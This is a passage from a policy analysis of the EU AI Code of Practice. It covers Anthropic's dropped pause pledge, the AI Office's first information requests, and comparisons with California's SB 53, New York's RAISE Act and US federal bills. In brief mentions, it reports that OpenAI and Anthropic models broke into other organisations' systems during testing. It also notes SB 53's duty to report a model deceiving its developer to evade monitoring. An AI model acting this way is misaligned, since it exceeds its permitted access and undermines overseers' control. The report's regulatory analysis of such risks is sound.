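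The drafters answered both sides by appealing to proportionality. In the opening pages of the third draft, they explain that a measure should be suitable and necessary for its purpose and should not impose an excessive burden. They had also dropped numerical performance indicators and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. Proportionality is a reasonable defence of a shorter text, but it does not explain why protection from retaliation should be optional, since promising not to punish staff is a very small burden for a company that does not intend to punish them.

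The chairs and vice-chairs seem to have noticed the gap, because they asked for an anonymous reporting channel on the day the Code was published. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. The final text dropped the third draft's requirement that companies tell their workers about such a channel every year.

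### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0 removed this language. It kept the protections already in place but turned some of the stronger safeguards, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

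Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause was that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If it paused alone, it argued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy discouraged a company from declaring that its model had crossed a threshold, because the company would then face a pause. Anthropic replaced the pledge with its Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

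The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, initially disliked the change. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They credit Anthropic with explaining in its Risk Reports why it decided to go ahead, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. Their main remaining criticism is that Anthropic sets its own goals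 and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could, for instance, require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

The Code still holds signatories to something like the old pledge. Under Commitment 4, a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them first and, where necessary, keep the model off the market. Article 55 contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic could therefore delete its public promise, but it would have to leave the Code to end the corresponding duty, and the Act would still apply.

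The weak point is that each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable" risk, though it has to justify them. A company could try to define acceptable risk by comparison with models already on the market, so that almost any release would pass once a competitor had released something equally dangerous. The AI Office should reject that reasoning, because a provider has to mitigate the risks of its own model whatever others have released. But it would have to argue the point, because the Code does not explicitly settle it.

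Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, and OpenAI already separates its voluntary policy from its framework for regulators. In principle, a separate document can satisfy the Code under any title, but it must cover everything that Commitment 1 requires, and the company must send it to the AI Office and follow it in practice.

The choice of document matters when a company loosens its voluntary policy. If that policy is also the framework on file with the AI Office, the company must explain each rewrite and send it to the office. If the filed framework is separate, the company can rewrite its public policy without notifying anyone, as long as it still follows the filed framework. The AI Office then enforces a different document from the one the public sees, and staff may not know which to follow when the two conflict. The office could reduce this problem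 by asking for both documents and comparing them. In February 2026 it could only have asked informally, since its powers to compel an answer were six months away.

The episode also weakens the claim that the Code merely wrote down existing practice. Even if that was true in July 2025, Anthropic loosened its public commitments seven months later, while the Code remained as strict as before.

### The first requests for information

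The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, explains that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

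Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some leading developers received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

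None of these topics is specifically about how a company assigns responsibility. The question about outside recommendations comes closest, because a company can answer it well only if someone has the job of receiving the advice and the authority to act on it.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers available where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue was apparently not enough with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing that summer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

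*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or January.

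Any investigation will face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. The Commission can answer that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it, but that argument is harder to make about a model that never goes on the market.

A broader objection is that the AI Office has to rely on definitions the companies wrote. Martino Lena argues that the Code specifies the steps at which a provider must disclose something but lets the provider decide what is relevant and how to describe it. One of her examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company could count refusals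 as failures, which would make its model look safer. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that it can compare how companies make them.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

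The objection is strongest for Commitment 4, under which a company uses its own criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It is weaker for Commitment 8, because the AI Office can check the relevant facts without defining dangerous capability. An organisation chart and the minutes of a few meetings would show whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also runs research teams, and whether anyone at Google DeepMind reports to the board on the adequacy of its risk management. The AI Office has had the authority to request these documents since August.

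## The Code's influence on other regimes

The Code's influence is clearer in company documents than in other governments' laws. California's SB 53 covers some of the same subjects, but its drafting history suggests it drew mainly on the companies' own practices and an earlier Californian bill. New York then took much of its RAISE Act from California.

### Telling influence from resemblance

Similar rules in two places can have three explanations. Lawmakers may have borrowed text or ideas from the Code. A company may apply one set of procedures everywhere because the EU requires them, which spreads the Code's rules without any new law. Or the Code and the other law may both draw on the company frameworks, without either having influenced the other.

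The best evidence that another regime borrowed from the Code would be a feature that was rare in company policies before July 2025, such as the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 or a monitoring executive with no role in research or products. A duty to publish a safety framework is weak evidence, because leading companies already published them. Dates and drafting records also help, since a clause that predates the Code cannot come from its final text. Evidence of company-wide compliance would be a global company policy that uses the Code's wording or structure, preferably one that cites the EU as the reason.

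### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Code came out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk if it has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could satisfy that clause without a board committee, a chief risk officer or an auditor, as long as it describes the practices it does have.

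Legislators working from Commitment 8 would probably have kept more of it, but the timing means they could have borrowed from the Code. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the bill's text of 8 July 2025 listed nine subjects for the framework, which did not include internal governance. The Code was published on 10 July. By 5 September the bill had the governance clause and a duty to review the framework every year, which resembles the Code's 12-month assessment. Both ideas could also have come from elsewhere, since the Seoul commitments covered internal governance and Anthropic already had a yearly review of its procedures.

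SB 53's supporters mostly credited the companies' own safety frameworks as the basis for the bill. One of the law's findings is that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, says that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", which is direct evidence that the bill and the Code have a common source in the companies' frameworks.

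The committee also wrote that the bill "draws inspiration" from the EU AI Act, from Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, and from an expert report that Newsom commissioned. The European influence is real but narrow. The July analysis links it to flexibility in deciding which developers the law covers, and credits the Act rather than the Code. SB 1047 had proposed safety protocols and outside audits before the Code existed.

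Wiener's office mentioned the EU mainly to contrast its rules with California's. It said that companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU's rules, whereas California's disclosures are less detailed but public.

On 11 August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Governor Newsom in a letter to treat developers that sign the Code as compliant with state requirements (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). California did not take up the idea. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a power for a state agency to recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as the bill, but no equivalent power for foreign rules.

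The Code could still have influence through another clause, which requires companies to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A signatory could cite Commitment 8 there but would not have to.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the Code came out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

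The borrowing is easy to document in New York's amendments to the RAISE Act, which largely follow California's SB 53. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, and the compromise replaced much of the text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York's incident clause, as reproduced by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, has the same four items as California's, in the same order and nearly the same words. The amendments also define large developers by revenue, as California does, instead of by computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

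New York also moved away from the Code in one respect. The final law omits the outside audits in the original bill, along with the whistleblower protections, MultiState reports. California had already dropped its own audit requirement, which would have started in 2030.

| | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Four responsibilities, allocated across the company | A description of internal governance practices | A published safety framework, largely on California's model |
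| Staff protection | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture | Ban on retaliation against certain staff; anonymous internal channel | Omitted from the final law |
| Disclosure | Full framework to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Published framework, with redactions; reasons for material changes within 30 days | Published framework and transparency reports |
| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

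California's law is stricter than the Code on staff protection. Its ban on retaliation is binding, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from its coverage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and send those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. The bill's July 2025 text required companies to share such reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anthropic's current policy of updating its board every quarter is closer to that provision than to anything in the Code.

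### Incident deadlines

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 that its model has caused an incident that all three regimes cover.

| Harm | The Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 3 March (2 days) | 16 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
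| Serious cybersecurity breach | 6 March (5 days) | 16 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Death of a person | 11 March (10 days) | 16 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 16 March (15 days) | 16 March | 9 a.m. on 4 March |

The company would have to report a death to New York a week before the AI Office, and to the AI Office five days before California. The Code sets the earliest of these deadlines only for incidents involving critical infrastructure. If people were still in imminent danger, however, California would require the company to alert the police or another suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 2 March.

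The periods for reporting an incident may start at different times. The Code's period runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, California's from when it discovers the incident, and New York's from when it learns that an incident occurred, as CIO Dive reports. A company that knew of a cyberattack for a week before tracing it to its own model could therefore have different deadlines under the Code and in New York.

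The definitions of a reportable incident matter at least as much as the reporting deadlines. If thieves stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and nobody was hurt, the Code would normally require a report within five days. California's SB 53 would not require one, because it covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 does require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm has followed.

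The drafting history also gives little evidence that SB 53 borrowed its reporting deadlines from the Code. The 15-day period was already in the bill's text of 8 July, two days before the final Code was published. It could have come from the AI Act, which uses the same period for high-risk systems. Wiener agreed to add the 24-hour rule after the Assembly committee compared the bill's 15 days with New York's 72 hours.

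### Company-wide compliance

CSET (2025) argued that the Code could have global effects because it applies to models, and companies are unlikely to train a separate model for each jurisdiction. The argument is weaker for internal governance, because a company can give a committee or board duties that apply in only one region. OpenAI, for example, assigned oversight "for EU purposes" to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

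Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is an uncertain example of company-wide compliance. Anthropic released it shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as its framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements". However, the announcement does not mention the Code, and Anthropic attributes much of the content to practices it had followed for years.

The risks covered by Anthropic's framework as announced also indicate that it was probably written for California first. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control by AI. These fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk well. The Code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which is not on Anthropic's list, so Anthropic would need to add to the framework or use another document to satisfy the Code.

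OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a better example, because one document serves both the Code and SB 53. Google DeepMind's current framework is the strongest evidence, because it closely follows the wording of Measures 8.1 and 1.3. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly as Google had signed the Code. They show that the Code changed the wording of Google DeepMind's framework, which is easier to change than who makes the company's decisions.

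METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has made such copying easier with its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any company may reuse. The template draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on company policies and SB 53, and a key marks which text comes from the Code and which from SB 53. Its section on risk responsibility covers the same three subjects as Commitment 8. That section was already in the August 2025 version, and METR added SB 53 as a source by November, after the bill became law.

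A company that used the template in California would adopt all four of the Code's responsibilities, although SB 53 requires only a description of internal governance. The Code would then influence Californian practice through compliance work, without any action by the state's legislators. However, METR says the template is not what it would recommend "absent regulatory requirements", and it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

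### Laws in South Korea and Japan

The final Code could not have been a source for two national AI laws in Asia, because both passed before it was published. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Officials could still draw on the Code when they write detailed guidance under either law. If that guidance required a monitoring executive independent of research and products, it would be good evidence that they had done so.

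### The federal bills

Three bills on advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards.
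- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to verify its safety.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The bills share with the Code the ideas of testing a model before release, involving outsiders and keeping a model off the market if it is too dangerous. But under the Code, the company judges whether the risk is acceptable by its own criteria, whereas the bills would give the government power to stop a release. None of the shared features that Hashim and colleagues describe concerns boards, risk officers or internal audit. The closest is a power in the SAFE AI Act to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which concerns control over AI development, not the division of responsibility among executives.

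The push for federal rules also has domestic causes. A coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards in a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups based their request on that summer's AI incidents and on whistleblowers' accounts, and the letter does not mention the EU. OpenAI had asked California to defer to the Code a year earlier, but it now wanted a tougher SB 53 and mandatory national standards. OpenAI's Lehane cited the technology's growing capabilities as a reason, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

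The White House has moved towards one feature of Commitment 8, external review. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The Code lists outside reviewers only "as appropriate", so the American demand may be stricter.

### Opposition and refusals

American officials have had political reasons not to copy the Code openly. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft. The National Law Review notes that President Trump later signed an executive order against state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order made any new AI regulation harder to defend, and a law based on a foreign code would have been easy to attack. These pressures also make the Code's influence harder to detect, because a legislator who borrowed from it would have had little reason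 to say so.

The Code has less influence on companies that refuse to sign it. Meta declined the whole Code, so it has not committed to allocating responsibility as Measure 8.1 requires. CSET expected the Code to indicate how much rigour regulators would want from companies that comply with the AI Act in other ways. The Code probably puts the least pressure on these companies in internal governance, because Article 55 does not cover it, and Meta can argue that it may organise itself however it likes as long as it manages the risks.

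xAI's partial refusal matters less here, because the one chapter it signed contains Commitment 8. If xAI now creates the oversight body that its 2025 policy lacked and cites the Code as the reason, that would be better evidence of influence than any similarity in wording.
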